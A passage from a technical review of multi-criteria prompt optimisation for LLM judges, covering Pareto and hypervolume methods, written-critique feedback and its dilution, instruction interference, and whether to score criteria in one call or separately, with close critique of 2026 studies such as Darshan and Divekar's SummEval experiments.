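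Hypervolume can also rise when no single prompt has become more useful. Darshan and Divekar ran one version of their optimiser in which models criticised and rewrote the instructions for all four criteria together. Without a validation gate, the average correlation never exceeded the starting prompt's 0.287, yet the hypervolume kept growing and reached 2.98. They conclude that the optimiser was finding specialist prompts, each good at something different. They may be right, but they computed the hypervolume over all the prompts accumulated so far, so adding prompts could never lower it, and lucky measurements would also raise it.

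The hypervolume of 2.98 is also less impressive than it looks. Correlations can't exceed 1, so a hypervolume measured from the origin can't either. The reference point was therefore presumably −1 on every criterion, which gives the starting prompt alone a hypervolume of about 2.7.

### Earlier optimisers for several objectives

Research on multi-objective prompt optimisation is less useful to developers of LLM judges than its titles suggest, because none of the six studies covered here tested judges. MORL-Prompt, MOPO and the 2026 work by Li and colleagues tested prompts for generating text. ParetoPrompt, by Zhao and colleagues, was tested on text generation and classification, and two other systems from 2026, CRAFT and MAGE, were tested on task accuracy. Any conflict these studies found between criteria may therefore not arise in judging.

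MORL-Prompt gives the clearest example of how optimising an average can sacrifice one criterion for another. Jafari and colleagues trained a small network to write five-token prompts for the Shakespeare task, using different ways of combining three scores into one reward. Training on the average produced the highest average score, 45.7 out of 100, but style scored 79.3 and content only 19.6. They call this *objective collapse*. Training on the product of the three scores raised content to 34.6 and lowered style to 57.8, for an average of 42.5. A product favours balance because one low factor pulls down the whole result; in the example above, it would choose B (0.09) over A (0.08). On a translation task, the two rewards gave almost the same scores, so training on the average doesn't always cause collapse. A product also works badly for correlations, because two negative correlations multiply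 to a positive number.

MOPO returns a set of prompts instead of one. It combines and paraphrases prompts for writing emotional texts, then selects among them with NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm that ranks candidates by dominance. The objectives were the scores of three emotion classifiers, each trained on a different kind of text. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger report that, compared with optimising for one classifier at a time, MOPO gained up to 15 percentage points across the objectives and lost 1 to 2 points on any single one.

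ParetoPrompt uses dominance as its training signal. A model writes two prompts for the same input. If one dominates the other, training makes the dominant prompt more likely. If neither does, training keeps their probabilities close, so the model keeps producing prompts that strike different compromises. On a task of turning negative restaurant reviews into positive ones, Zhao and colleagues measured a hypervolume of 2,406, compared with 1,429 when they rewarded hypervolume directly and 572 when they rewarded the sum of the scores.

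They also trained prompts for fluency using one measure and tested them using another. The training measure was perplexity, which reflects how predictable a text is to a language model, and the test measure was a grammar classifier. On one dataset of reviews, the switch lowered the hypervolume reward's result from 40.4 to 20.5, but the better version of ParetoPrompt only fell from 40.6 to 39.8. On a dataset of Yahoo questions, though, ParetoPrompt fell from 48.2 to 35.5. A change of measure is certain to preserve which prompts dominate others only if both measures rank prompts in the same order. Measures of a judge's agreement, such as Spearman correlation and mean absolute error, often don't, so a front built on one of them may not be a front on the other.

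### Newer work on budgets, length and stability

Li and colleagues start from a finished list of candidate prompts and ask how to spend a limited number of test runs on them. They treat the prompts as a *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Their method for finding the best feasible prompt, GENSEC, works in rounds:

1. It runs the remaining prompts on a few examples and estimates their scores.
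2. It ranks the prompts that appear to meet the minimum level by their main score.
3. Below them, it ranks the others by how close they come to the minimum.
4. It drops the lowest-ranked prompts and spends the next round's budget on the rest.

A related method, GENPSI, looks for the whole Pareto front. Li and colleagues tested both methods on news summaries, where the objectives were overlap with a reference summary and brevity. In the two settings where GENSEC helped most, it recovered more than 80% of the best feasible prompt's score in one and more than 90% in the other once the budget was large enough, while spreading the runs evenly recovered 20% to 50%. The gap was much smaller for the front, where GENPSI recovered about 90% of the true hypervolume and even spreading recovered between 80% and 90%. The scoring probably explains part of this difference, because a chosen prompt counted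 as zero if it missed the minimum by more than a tenth, whereas a slightly wrong front loses little hypervolume.

The idea should transfer to judges, since human labels are expensive and every test of a prompt uses model calls. However, the method averages scores from individual examples. That works for exact matches or absolute errors, but a Spearman correlation can't be computed from a single example, so a developer would have to estimate it from batches.

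*CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the trade-off that judges do share, between accuracy and prompt length. One part of the system elaborates prompts to raise accuracy and another condenses them. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, elaboration alone reached a best accuracy of 63%, and its shortest acceptable prompt had 1,013 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). Condensing alone shortened the prompt to 279 tokens but reached only 53%. With both parts, the best accuracy was again 63% and the shortest acceptable prompt had 512 tokens.

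Across six benchmarks, CRAFT had the best overall rank, although it came third on cost. The ranking somewhat favours CRAFT, because a third of it is based on the quality of the front, which CRAFT searches for. Optimising a weighted average mostly found prompts at whichever end of the front the weights favoured, but the version with equal weights still came third overall.

Choosing well among several criteria is little help if all the candidate prompts are worse than the original. *MAGE* (Singh, 2026) adds Pareto selection over accuracy, brevity and safety to GEPA. With 30 training examples, every version of MAGE on average made the prompt for hard arithmetic problems worse. The starting prompt scored 62.4% and a handwritten prompt with step-by-step instructions scored 70.0%, while MAGE averaged 39.3% with three candidates per round and 55.6% with five. Going from three candidates to five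 also raised the standard deviation between runs from 4.7 to 17.5 points, so a developer who ran the optimiser once could get a much better or much worse prompt than the mean suggests. The five-candidate figures rest on only three runs.

### How an average hides a loss

Darshan and Divekar's results on SummEval show the problem in a real judge. They compared the starting prompt, which graded all four criteria in one request, with four prompts that they tuned and ran separately.

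| Criterion | Starting prompt | Four tuned prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.366 | 0.350 | −0.016 |
| Relevance | 0.208 | 0.168 | −0.040 |
| Coherence | 0.308 | 0.338 | +0.030 |
| Consistency | 0.256 | 0.363 | +0.107 |
| Average | 0.284 | 0.305 | +0.020 |

The average improved only because consistency did. Two of the four criteria got worse, and the average without consistency fell from 0.294 to 0.285. The new prompts are the better choice for a judge meant mainly to catch factual errors, but the old one is better for picking summaries with the right content. The comparison doesn't show that rewording caused the losses, because the number of requests also changed.

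Averaging can also happen earlier, before anyone compares the judge with people. Kleinkop and colleagues had human ratings of each conversation turn for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and combined the three into one target score. A turn rated 5, 5 and 2 then has the same target as one rated 4, 4 and 4, so the target doesn't show the optimiser which quality people objected to. Because the judge also returns a single score, nobody can check whether it recognises toxicity. Averaging agreement scores at least leaves the separate scores available.

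Granqvist and colleagues also tuned their chemistry judge for its mean agreement over four criteria, but they reported one criterion separately. Tuning reduced the judge's known bias on completeness from −0.12 to −0.08. These figures can't be averages over the ten held-out questions, because grades moved in half-point steps and an average over ten would be a multiple of 0.05. They are consistent with averages over all 30 questions, including the 20 that supplied the worked examples.

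### A minimum level for every criterion

The remedy is to report the agreement on every criterion, before and after tuning, and to set a minimum for each. The developer can still use an average to choose among the prompts that meet every minimum.

The minimum can be relative or absolute. Kumar and colleagues use a relative minimum when they report costs, accepting a prompt only if it keeps at least 95% of the starting prompt's score. In the table above, fluency would pass under this rule because it kept 96%, and relevance would fail because it kept 81%. A relative minimum guards against a large drop in score, but relevance would pass if its correlation stayed at the starting prompt's 0.208. To rule out a judge that is too poor for its job, the developer needs an absolute minimum and should set it before seeing the results.

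Either kind needs some allowance for chance. Darshan and Divekar tested on 480 summaries. With a sample that size, chance typically moves a correlation of 0.2 by about 0.04 in either direction, and the drop in relevance is no larger than that. They compared both prompts on the same summaries and averaged over several runs, which makes the difference somewhat more certain. But a 95% rule would allow relevance to fall by only 0.01, so it would often reject harmless rewrites. False alarms also become more likely with more criteria. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm will occur about 40% of the time. A developer with few labels therefore has to choose between labelling more texts and setting a looser minimum, which lets some real damage through.

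## Giving the optimiser written feedback on several criteria

A minimum score for each criterion rejects a bad rewrite only after the optimiser has written it. Feedback on every criterion might produce better rewrites, but advice for one criterion can conflict with advice for another. Researchers who train neural networks on several tasks faced this problem earlier and have mathematical tools for it, but these don't apply to written critiques. There is little evidence so far about what works instead.

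### How numerical training settles conflicts

Suppose a network with two parameters learns two tasks, whose gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). (Strictly, a gradient points towards higher error and training moves the opposite way, but the arithmetic is the same.) The first task improves when the first parameter rises, while the second task improves when the first parameter falls and the second rises. Adding the gradients gives (0, 1), which helps the second task and has no effect on the first.

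Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a correction called PCGrad. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, which means that they point more than 90 degrees apart. Here the dot product is −1. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that works against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂ = (1, 0) + ½ (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5).

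The new g₁ is at right angles to g₂, so a small step along it no longer harms the second task. The same operation turns g₂ into (0, 1). The sum is now (0.5, 1.5), which improves both tasks.

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) applied another method, MGDA, to deep networks. MGDA uses the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. In the example, this is (0.2, 0.4), which improves both tasks equally. *A Simple General Approach to Balance Task Difficulty in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) explains that if the shortest vector is zero, no direction improves every task and MGDA stops.

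Conflicting gradients don't always need correcting. Yu and colleagues point out that the plain average of the gradients is the right direction for improving average performance. They expect conflict to do harm when one gradient is much larger than the other and the error curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less than predicted and hurts the other more. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad works well in practice only if it takes the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always correct.

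### Why critiques can't be projected

The software can combine written critiques only by pasting them together or asking a model to reconcile them. Unlike vectors, critiques have no length and no angle between them, so no formula can subtract one from another. Darshan and Divekar give the example of "Make the coherence rubric more specific" and "simplify the fluency criteria".

A numerical gradient covers every shared parameter, so it shows how a change made for one task would affect another. A written critique of the fluency instructions recommends a change to the fluency line, but it does not show whether making that line longer will change the relevance scores. Two critiques can therefore be compatible as advice and still produce a prompt that scores worse on one criterion. The developer has to run the new prompt on labelled examples to check.

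Methods borrowed from numerical training have had little success with prompts. Jafari and colleagues could use MGDA because a trainable network wrote their prompts, but it balanced the criteria less well than multiplying the scores. SPLICE, by Acharya and colleagues, imitates *momentum*, which smooths noisy gradients by averaging recent ones. Since critiques can't be averaged, SPLICE gives the last five critiques, and the gain that followed each, to the model that writes the edits. Across eight matched pairs of runs on a judge prompt, this helped in three and hurt in five, and the mean difference in correlation was only 0.009. On a sentiment task, showing the last ten critiques instead of five lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

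### Five ways of dividing the feedback

Darshan and Divekar's May 2026 experiment provides the most direct evidence on multi-criteria feedback for judges. They used 160 article-summary pairs from SummEval for training and 480 for testing. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was the judge. A much larger model from the same family, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote the critiques and new prompts. Every run began with the bare instruction "Rate from 1 to 5" for each criterion and lasted 12 steps.

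The experiment varied how much the larger model processed at once. A three-letter code describes TextGrad's loss, gradient and optimiser stages, in that order. S means the stage handles each criterion separately, and C means it handles all four together.

| Mode | Loss: what went wrong | Gradient: how to change the instructions | Optimiser: the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One criterion, in its own run | One criterion, in its own run | One criterion, in its own run |
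| SSS | One criterion at a time | One criterion at a time | One criterion at a time |
| SSC | One criterion at a time | One criterion at a time | All four together |
| SCC | One criterion at a time | All four together | All four together |
| CCC | All four together | All four together | All four together |

Each of the four coded modes produces one prompt, which the judge uses to score all the criteria in one request, whereas single-criterion tuning produces four prompts. In SSC the critic reads about one criterion at a time, while in SCC it turns criticisms about all four into one set of edits.

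Darshan and Divekar ran each mode three times with a validation gate and three times without one. The gate used another 100 pairs and rejected any rewrite that raised the mean absolute error. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the human scores, averaged over criteria and runs, at the start and at the best step. Because of rounding, some gains differ by 0.001 from the difference between the displayed scores.

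| Mode | With gate | Gain | Without gate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.274 to 0.305 | +0.031 | 0.269 to 0.284 | +0.015 |
| SSS | 0.284, never exceeded | 0 | 0.283, never exceeded | 0 |
| SSC | 0.289, never exceeded | 0 | 0.283 to 0.291 | +0.007 |
| SCC | 0.282, never exceeded | 0 | 0.282, never exceeded | 0 |
| CCC | 0.285 to 0.296 | +0.012 | 0.287, never exceeded | 0 |

In six of the ten configurations, no rewritten prompt beat "Rate from 1 to 5". This is striking because the best step appears to have been chosen by its score on the test pairs, which favours the rewrites. If rewriting had no effect on average, at least one of the 12 later prompts would usually have beaten the first by luck. Without a gate, three of the four joint modes never beat the first prompt, so many of their rewrites were probably harmful. SSC did well at step 2 but fell to 0.184 by step 7, a loss far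 too large to be noise. The gate mostly prevented such losses but did not produce gains.

Single-criterion tuning did better, but part of its gain made up for a lower starting score. Without the gate, it ended at 0.284, about the same as the joint prompts scored before tuning.

### Gradient dilution

Darshan and Divekar attribute the failure of SCC and CCC to *gradient dilution*, the loss of criterion-specific advice when one critique has to cover several criteria. Suppose the judge overlooks a wrong date in one summary and marks another down too much for a stray bracket. A critic that reads only about consistency might recommend a rule on how much a wrong date should lower the score, whereas one that reads about every criterion might recommend defining all the scores more clearly, which is sound but of little use. The idea extends "rule dilution" from the CARO paper, which concerns different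 kinds of error within one criterion.

To measure dilution, Darshan and Divekar had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate from 1 to 10 how well each critique focused on a given criterion. The average was 9.0 when the critic handled one criterion at a time and 3.7 when it handled all four, with no overlap between the two groups. They also had Claude rate how faithfully each rewrite followed its critique. This *adherence* averaged between 7.8 and 8.8 in every mode, so the optimiser was following the critiques. They conclude that the quality of the critiques was the bottleneck.

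The specificity scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Claude's instructions reserved a score of 1 for critiques that were completely generic or mostly addressed other criteria. A critique that covers four criteria equally spends three quarters of its length on criteria other than the one Claude is scoring, so it would get a low score even if its advice on each criterion were excellent. The adherence question avoided this problem by telling Claude to consider only the suggestions about the criterion being scored. The specificity question would have been a fairer test if it had done the same.

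The differences between criteria are harder to dismiss. In the modes with joint critiques, coherence scored about 5 and consistency about 2.5. If attention had been divided evenly, the scores should have been similar. Darshan and Divekar suggest that the critic falls back on general advice about good writing, which resembles advice on coherence. Claude may also have counted this general advice as advice on coherence. Either way, joint critiques probably gave consistency less useful attention, and consistency gained most from being tuned alone.

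Even if dilution is real, it may not be why the judge failed to improve. In SSS, the critiques were specific and the optimiser followed them closely, yet no rewrite beat the starting prompt. Darshan and Divekar attribute this to instruction interference, because instructions that they had tuned separately also did badly in a combined prompt. SCC and CCC also end in a combined prompt, so if interference is enough to explain the failure in SSS, it is enough to explain theirs without dilution.

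CCC, where every stage was combined, was also the only joint mode to improve with the gate. Darshan and Divekar suggest that combined feedback may occasionally produce complementary advice, but note that this gain isn't statistically significant. Hypervolume doesn't resolve the question, because it didn't vary consistently with the type of critique. Without the gate, the two modes with joint critiques had the lowest final hypervolume of the four (SCC, 2.779) and the highest (CCC, 2.983).

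### Why the small differences mean little

Some of the gains are no larger than the noise. The same starting prompt scored from 0.282 to 0.289 in the joint modes, even though each score was an average of three runs. SSC's gain without the gate was 0.007, which is as large as this spread.

The choice of test summaries adds more uncertainty, about 0.04 for a single correlation on 480 pairs (from (1 − ρ²) / √n). Averaging over four criteria would halve this if their errors were independent, but all four use the same summaries, so the true figure is between 0.02 and 0.04. The three runs appear to share one test set, in which case averaging over them doesn't reduce this part of the error. Many of the 480 summaries also describe the same articles, since SummEval has only 100, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

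Comparing two prompts on the same summaries cancels some of the noise. Even so, CCC's 0.012 could easily be chance, and the 0.031 from single-criterion tuning is suggestive at best, particularly because it is the highest of 12 later steps. The data are insufficient to rank the joint modes, but they support the conclusion that this optimiser, with this small judge, didn't reliably improve on a one-line instruction.

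### The result with a stronger judge

Darshan and Divekar repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v4, a stronger model, and this time every mode improved. Single-criterion tuning gained 0.117, while the joint modes gained between 0.026 and 0.039. Separate critiques were again more specific than joint ones, with average specificity scores of 8.78 and 4.25. In another test, they replaced only the model that wrote the critiques, and specificity again fell by about half from SSC to SCC.

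They treat the replication as confirmation of the pattern. It does confirm that joint critiques score lower on their measure and that tuning each criterion alone works best. But it weakens the claim that dilution stops a judge from improving, because the judge improved despite the dilution. If specific critiques mattered much, SSS and SSC should have gained clearly more than SCC and CCC, but the gains of all four are within 0.013 of one another, too close to tell apart.

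The large gap is between single-criterion tuning and every other method, including SSS. The critiques in SSS were just as specific, so something other than the critiques must explain most of the gap. One possible cause is interference between the finished instructions. Another is the gate, which presumably accepted or rejected the rewrites of all four lines together. If so, it would reject a good new line for consistency whenever the other three were bad, while single-criterion tuning could keep it.

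In the replication with the stronger judge, joint tuning seems to bring a small gain and separate tuning a much larger one, whereas the small judge's results might have led a developer to conclude that multi-criteria tuning was pointless. The evidence still comes from a single dataset of news summaries, in which the human scores for fluency and consistency barely vary.

### A joint rubric that did improve

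One prompt for several criteria may be able to gain more than this. Acharya and colleagues found an improvement of 0.12 on HelpSteer2, where their judge rated chatbot replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity of language and verbosity. In the terms of the earlier experiment, SPLICE's critic combines the reading but separates the advice. It reads the results for the whole prompt and returns separate notes on the strengths and failures of each section, plus a short summary of the direction to take.

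The two studies differ in too many ways to show that this arrangement caused the gain. The HelpSteer2 judge started with a handwritten rubric that described every level of every criterion, and the six judge models included some of the strongest available. SPLICE also selected prompts by the same correlation it reported, while Darshan and Divekar's gate used absolute error. Keeping several candidate prompts also mattered, since a version of SPLICE that kept only one, as TextGrad does, gained 0.055, less than half as much as the full version.

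Acharya and colleagues also measured this gain on SPLICE's selection examples, where a prompt can look much better than it is. In one set of runs on the sentiment task, the chosen prompts gained 5.9 percentage points on the selection examples but only 0.1 on the test set.

The rubric in the optimised prompt now states that complexity and verbosity are descriptive, so a low score on either must not reduce the overall score, because a simple reply can be excellent. A critic that read only about verbosity would have little reason to propose this rule, since it concerns how the scores relate to one another. However, the overall score wasn't part of the correlation that SPLICE maximised, so the rule could have contributed to the gain only indirectly, perhaps by encouraging the judge to keep the criteria separate.

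### Remedies for diluted feedback

The simplest remedy is to write a separate critique for each criterion, which SSS and SSC already test. Separate critiques require four model calls per step instead of one, but they let the developer trace each new instruction back to the errors behind it. That is a decent reason to use them, even though neither experiment showed a measurable gain in agreement over joint critiques.

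Darshan and Divekar also propose, but haven't tested, a router that starts with a joint critique and switches to separate ones when specificity falls below a threshold. Their data suggest that it would save little, because the specificity scores of joint and separate critiques didn't overlap. A threshold high enough to ensure critiques as specific as the separate ones would reject almost every joint critique, so the router would usually have to generate and rate a joint critique and then generate separate ones anyway.

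Their most ambitious proposal is to convert critiques into numbers so that software can detect conflicts and project them away, as PCGrad does. An *embedding* model can turn a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPGD*, built an optimiser that does the detecting but not the projecting. It works in four stages:

1. Four specialised critics examine the prompt's errors, covering the clarity of the instructions, the choice of examples, the output format and the style.
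2. An embedding model converts their critiques to vectors, and the software treats two critiques as conflicting if their cosine similarity is below 0.3. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)
3. The software groups similar critiques and keeps dissimilar ones apart.
4. A language model merges each group into one critique, with instructions to give more weight to critics whose advice has helped before.

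MAPGD's weak point is its definition of a conflict. For Yu and colleagues, two gradients conflict only if their cosine similarity is negative, meaning that progress on one task undoes progress on the other. Two critiques with a similarity of 0.2 may just be about different things. MAPGD would probably treat "check every date against the article" and "ignore stray brackets" as a conflict, although a judge can easily do both. It would probably treat "be stricter with short summaries" and "be more lenient with short summaries" as similar, because they share a subject and most of their words. MAPGD therefore sorts critiques by topic more than it finds contradictions. When each criterion is its own topic, this mostly recreates the separate critiques that a developer could have requested from the start.

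Han and colleagues found gains on four classification tasks. Using GPT-3.5, MAPGD reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.88 at recognising attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, compared with 0.83 for ProTeGi. Grouping the critiques raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.05 over a version with neither grouping nor weighting. But each test set had only 150 examples, and the results vary between experiments. On a dataset of political statements, the full system scored 0.71 in the main comparison and 0.65 in the test of its components, while ProTeGi scored 0.66. None of the tasks had several criteria, so the results show that a developer can embed and group critiques, but not whether this helps a multi-criteria judge.

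*AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) groups critiques with a language model instead of an embedding. The model sorts them by the correction they call for and writes one general critique for each group. The optimiser then tries the resulting rewrites one at a time, starting with the largest group. It keeps a rewrite only if the new prompt does better both on the failures that led to it and on a separate validation set. AgentGrad beat the other optimisers on five benchmarks for systems of several cooperating models. Each benchmark had a single score to maximise, and the results also reflect AgentGrad's method of finding which model caused a failure.

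### Adding requirements to existing optimisers

A developer could also keep an ordinary optimiser and add the neglected criteria to its feedback. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested this on question answering, with hypotheses and measures fixed in advance. The prompt required output only in JSON, a format that software can read. It also required citations, brevity and an admission when the source text didn't contain the answer. In one condition, the optimisers received feedback only on whether answers were correct. In another, any violation of the requirements reduced an answer's score to zero, and GEPA and TextGrad also received a written note of the violation.

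| On the HotpotQA dataset | GEPA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, accuracy feedback only | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| Correct answers, with violations included | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| Valid format, accuracy feedback only | 19.2% | 63.6% |
| Valid format, with violations included | 73.7% | 78.4% |

Both optimisers acted on the extra feedback, but accuracy fell in both cases. The task partly explains this trade-off, because the more accurate prompts led the model to reason in writing before it answered, which the format forbade. A limit of 200 tokens per response also cut off many of these responses before they reached an answer. The trade-off might therefore be smaller for a judge with a fixed output format and a higher token limit.

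A third optimiser, MIPROv2, received the zero scores without the written notes. It returned the starting prompt in all six runs on question answering. That prompt broke the format rule in more than 90% of its responses, so almost everything scored zero and MIPROv2 had very little basis for choosing between candidates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written feedback, because MIPROv2 also searches differently, but it illustrates why such feedback can be valuable when several requirements are combined into one strict score.

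Han and Kim also tried filtering the optimised prompts instead of changing the feedback. Their filter rejected any prompt that did worse on balance on even one requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimised candidates, so the whole gain in accuracy was lost. In three of the nine runs, it would also have rejected the starting prompt, which failed by one or two examples when they retested it.

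A gate that tests one rewritten line of the judge's prompt at a time might avoid both this problem and the loss of good lines when a package is rejected. After a round of separate critiques, the software would insert only the new consistency line, check agreement on all four criteria with some allowance for noise, then move on to the next line. This would measure the side effects that critiques leave out. With 100 validation examples and four lines, it would take about 400 judge calls per step, or 4,800 over 12 steps, fewer than CARO makes for one grading task. AgentGrad's success with one-at-a-time testing makes the idea plausible, but none of these studies tried it on a judge with several criteria.

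## Scoring all criteria in one call or one at a time

A developer who has a good instruction for each criterion still has to decide how to send them to the judge. A *joint call* asks for all the scores in one request, while *separate calls* ask for one score each. Separate calls keep the instructions from interfering with one another, but they cost more, and in some experiments their scores agreed less well with human scores.

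### Good instructions that did badly together

Darshan and Divekar took the best-performing instruction for each of the four criteria from their single-criterion runs and combined them in one prompt. They chose the instructions by their correlation on the test summaries, which should have biased the result upward, but the combined prompt had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.220. This compares with 0.305 for the tuned prompts in separate calls and 0.284 for the original joint prompt, which just said "Rate from 1 to 5" for each criterion. They call this loss *instruction interference*.

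With the original one-line instructions, the same judge, Qwen3-8B, did about as well in one call (0.282 to 0.289) as in four (0.274), so the joint call alone can't explain the loss. Darshan and Divekar built five more combined prompts, choosing the instructions by other measures or from runs without a validation gate. These scored between 0.120 and 0.232, so the loss doesn't depend on one unlucky choice of instructions.

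They attribute this to the large differences in length between the instructions. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction still had about 4. They think long instructions influence the judge too much and short ones too little. But no experiment isolated the effect of length, and the scores for individual criteria fit the explanation poorly. Relevance had the shortest instruction, so its correlation should have fallen, but it rose from 0.208 with the original joint prompt to 0.257. Consistency fell from 0.256 to 0.105. The average implies that the combined correlation for fluency and coherence also fell, from 0.674 to about 0.52, even though fluency had the longest instruction.

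The instructions may instead have conflicted in content, since the optimiser wrote each one for a prompt with no other instructions. Or a small model may perform poorly with a long prompt. Cutting all four instructions to the same length and repeating the test would help distinguish between these explanations.

Darshan and Divekar conclude that individually good instructions can hurt performance when combined. They write that each chosen instruction beats the baseline on its own criterion, but their averages over three runs don't support this for fluency and relevance, where the tuned prompts did worse than the starting prompt. The best instruction from a single run may have done better, although a relevance instruction of about 4 tokens can hardly differ from the original. The test therefore shows that these four instructions did badly together, but not that each was good on its own.

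They suggest two remedies but tested neither. One is to keep the instructions at similar lengths during tuning, which is easy but helps only if length is the cause. The other is to block the model's attention to the other instructions while it writes each score. That requires access to the model's internals, so it isn't an option for most commercial judges.

### A stronger judge did better with all four criteria

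Darshan and Divekar ran the combination test only on the small judge. Their other results with DeepSeek v4 suggest that interference is less of a problem for a stronger judge. The table shows average correlations with the validation gate, before tuning and at the best step.

| Judge | Instructions | Separate calls | Joint call, four tuning modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | "Rate from 1 to 5" | 0.274 | 0.282 to 0.289 |
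| Qwen3-8B | Best step of tuning | 0.305 | 0.282 to 0.296 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | "Rate from 1 to 5" | 0.287 | 0.379 to 0.390 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | Best step of tuning | 0.403 | 0.409 to 0.429 |

Without tuning, DeepSeek did much better when it scored all four criteria together than when it scored them one at a time. Single-criterion tuning produced a large gain, 0.117, but most of it made up for the poor start, and four tuned prompts in four calls still ended slightly below the tuned joint prompts. One of those joint prompts, which reached 0.421, came from SSS, the mode in which the optimiser writes each instruction separately. DeepSeek could evidently follow four separately written instructions in one prompt.

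The poor start is probably because a bare instruction to rate coherence doesn't explain what coherence covers, so a judge that receives only this instruction may rate the summary's general quality. In a joint call, the prompt also names fluency, relevance and consistency, which implies that coherence is something different. Tuned instructions define each criterion explicitly, so naming the others no longer adds much. If this is right, a developer could get part of the joint call's benefit in separate calls by listing the other criteria and telling the judge to leave them out of the score.

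### Three direct comparisons

Three other studies from 2026 compared joint and separate calls while keeping the criteria the same. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied judges that provide the training signal for other models. Mikhailov and colleagues built PRIMEAPE to test judges in several languages. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) mainly compared LLM judges with classifiers that return probabilities, but also ran each LLM judge both ways.

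| | Judges | Task | Written reasons | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B | Yes/no checks of answers to medical and science questions | Before each verdict | Majority vote of three stronger models |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Twelve models, from Phi-4-mini to GPT-5 | Choosing between two responses, or a tie, on five criteria | With and without | One annotator per pair, with a later review |
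| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes/no checks and graded scales, on average 2 to 10 criteria per text | With each verdict | Human labels from seven public datasets |

Zhang and colleagues had each judge check answers by two small models in two subjects, for a total of eight settings. Scoring all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of them. If the settings were independent, chance alone would lower accuracy in seven or more about 4% of the time, but they share judges and questions. The harm was mostly in the smaller judge, which accepted more of the answers that met a criterion but also more of those that didn't.

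The smaller judge also distinguished less between answers when it scored all criteria in one call. On science questions, Zhang and colleagues counted how often all eight answers to the same question received the same total score. With the 3B judge, joint calls raised this share from 4.7% to 25.3% for one answering model and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. With the 20B judge, the share rose only from 6.4% to 6.6% in one case and from 4.3% to 7.6% in the other. A model in training learns nothing from a group of identical scores. After training, joint calls gave the better result in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

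The response pairs in PRIMEAPE come from 243 instructions. The 125 English instructions include open questions and requests for summaries. Annotators and researchers translated 20 of these into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Five models answered each instruction, which gives ten possible pairs per instruction. The five criteria are relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and annotators could declare a tie on any of them.

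Mikhailov and colleagues then had the judges score the criteria in one call or in separate calls, with or without a written reason, or *rationale*, before each verdict. They measured agreement with *macro-F1*, which computes an F1 score for each possible answer (A, B or tie) and averages the three, so that rare answers count as much as common ones. Switching from joint to separate calls lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points out of 100 without rationales and by 3.0 points with them. With rationales, all twelve judges did worse when the calls were separate.

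The 0.2-point difference isn't evidence for either arrangement. Mikhailov and colleagues chose the prompts by their results in joint calls, on the same pairs they used for the final comparison. Prompts chosen for separate calls could easily have reversed so small a gap. The 3.0-point difference is harder to explain this way, because the choice among their three prompts usually made a smaller difference than that.

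Rao and Callison-Burch found little difference in accuracy between scoring all criteria in one call and scoring them one at a time. They compared the two methods for three judges on nine sets of texts, which gave 27 comparisons. Accuracy changed significantly in 4 of them. In another 16, the data were precise enough to rule out a change of more than 5 points, and the other 7 were inconclusive. Joint calls significantly raised accuracy on essays by English learners, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. They significantly lowered it by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions and by 4.5 for Gemini on HelpSteer2. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the gains on essays clearly remained significant.

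Those gains seem to come partly from less harsh scoring. Luna's essay scores were 1.28 levels too low on average with separate calls and 1.05 too low with joint calls. Its overall accuracy rose from 14% to 20%, which is still poor, since human raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time. Accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion.

### Why the results differ

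The strength of the judge explains part of the disagreement. Joint calls did the most harm to a model with 3 billion parameters, and the combination test failed on one with 8 billion. DeepSeek v4 and the three judges in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch coped well. But PRIMEAPE includes several small judges, and with rationales they too did better in joint calls.

In PRIMEAPE, rationales raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 in separate ones. These two changes account for almost the whole gap between the arrangements. The gain in joint calls came from the three weakest judges, which improved by 7.0 points on average, largely because they more often returned an answer that the software could read. The averages imply that the other nine judges lost about half a point. The loss in separate calls is more relevant for a strong judge.

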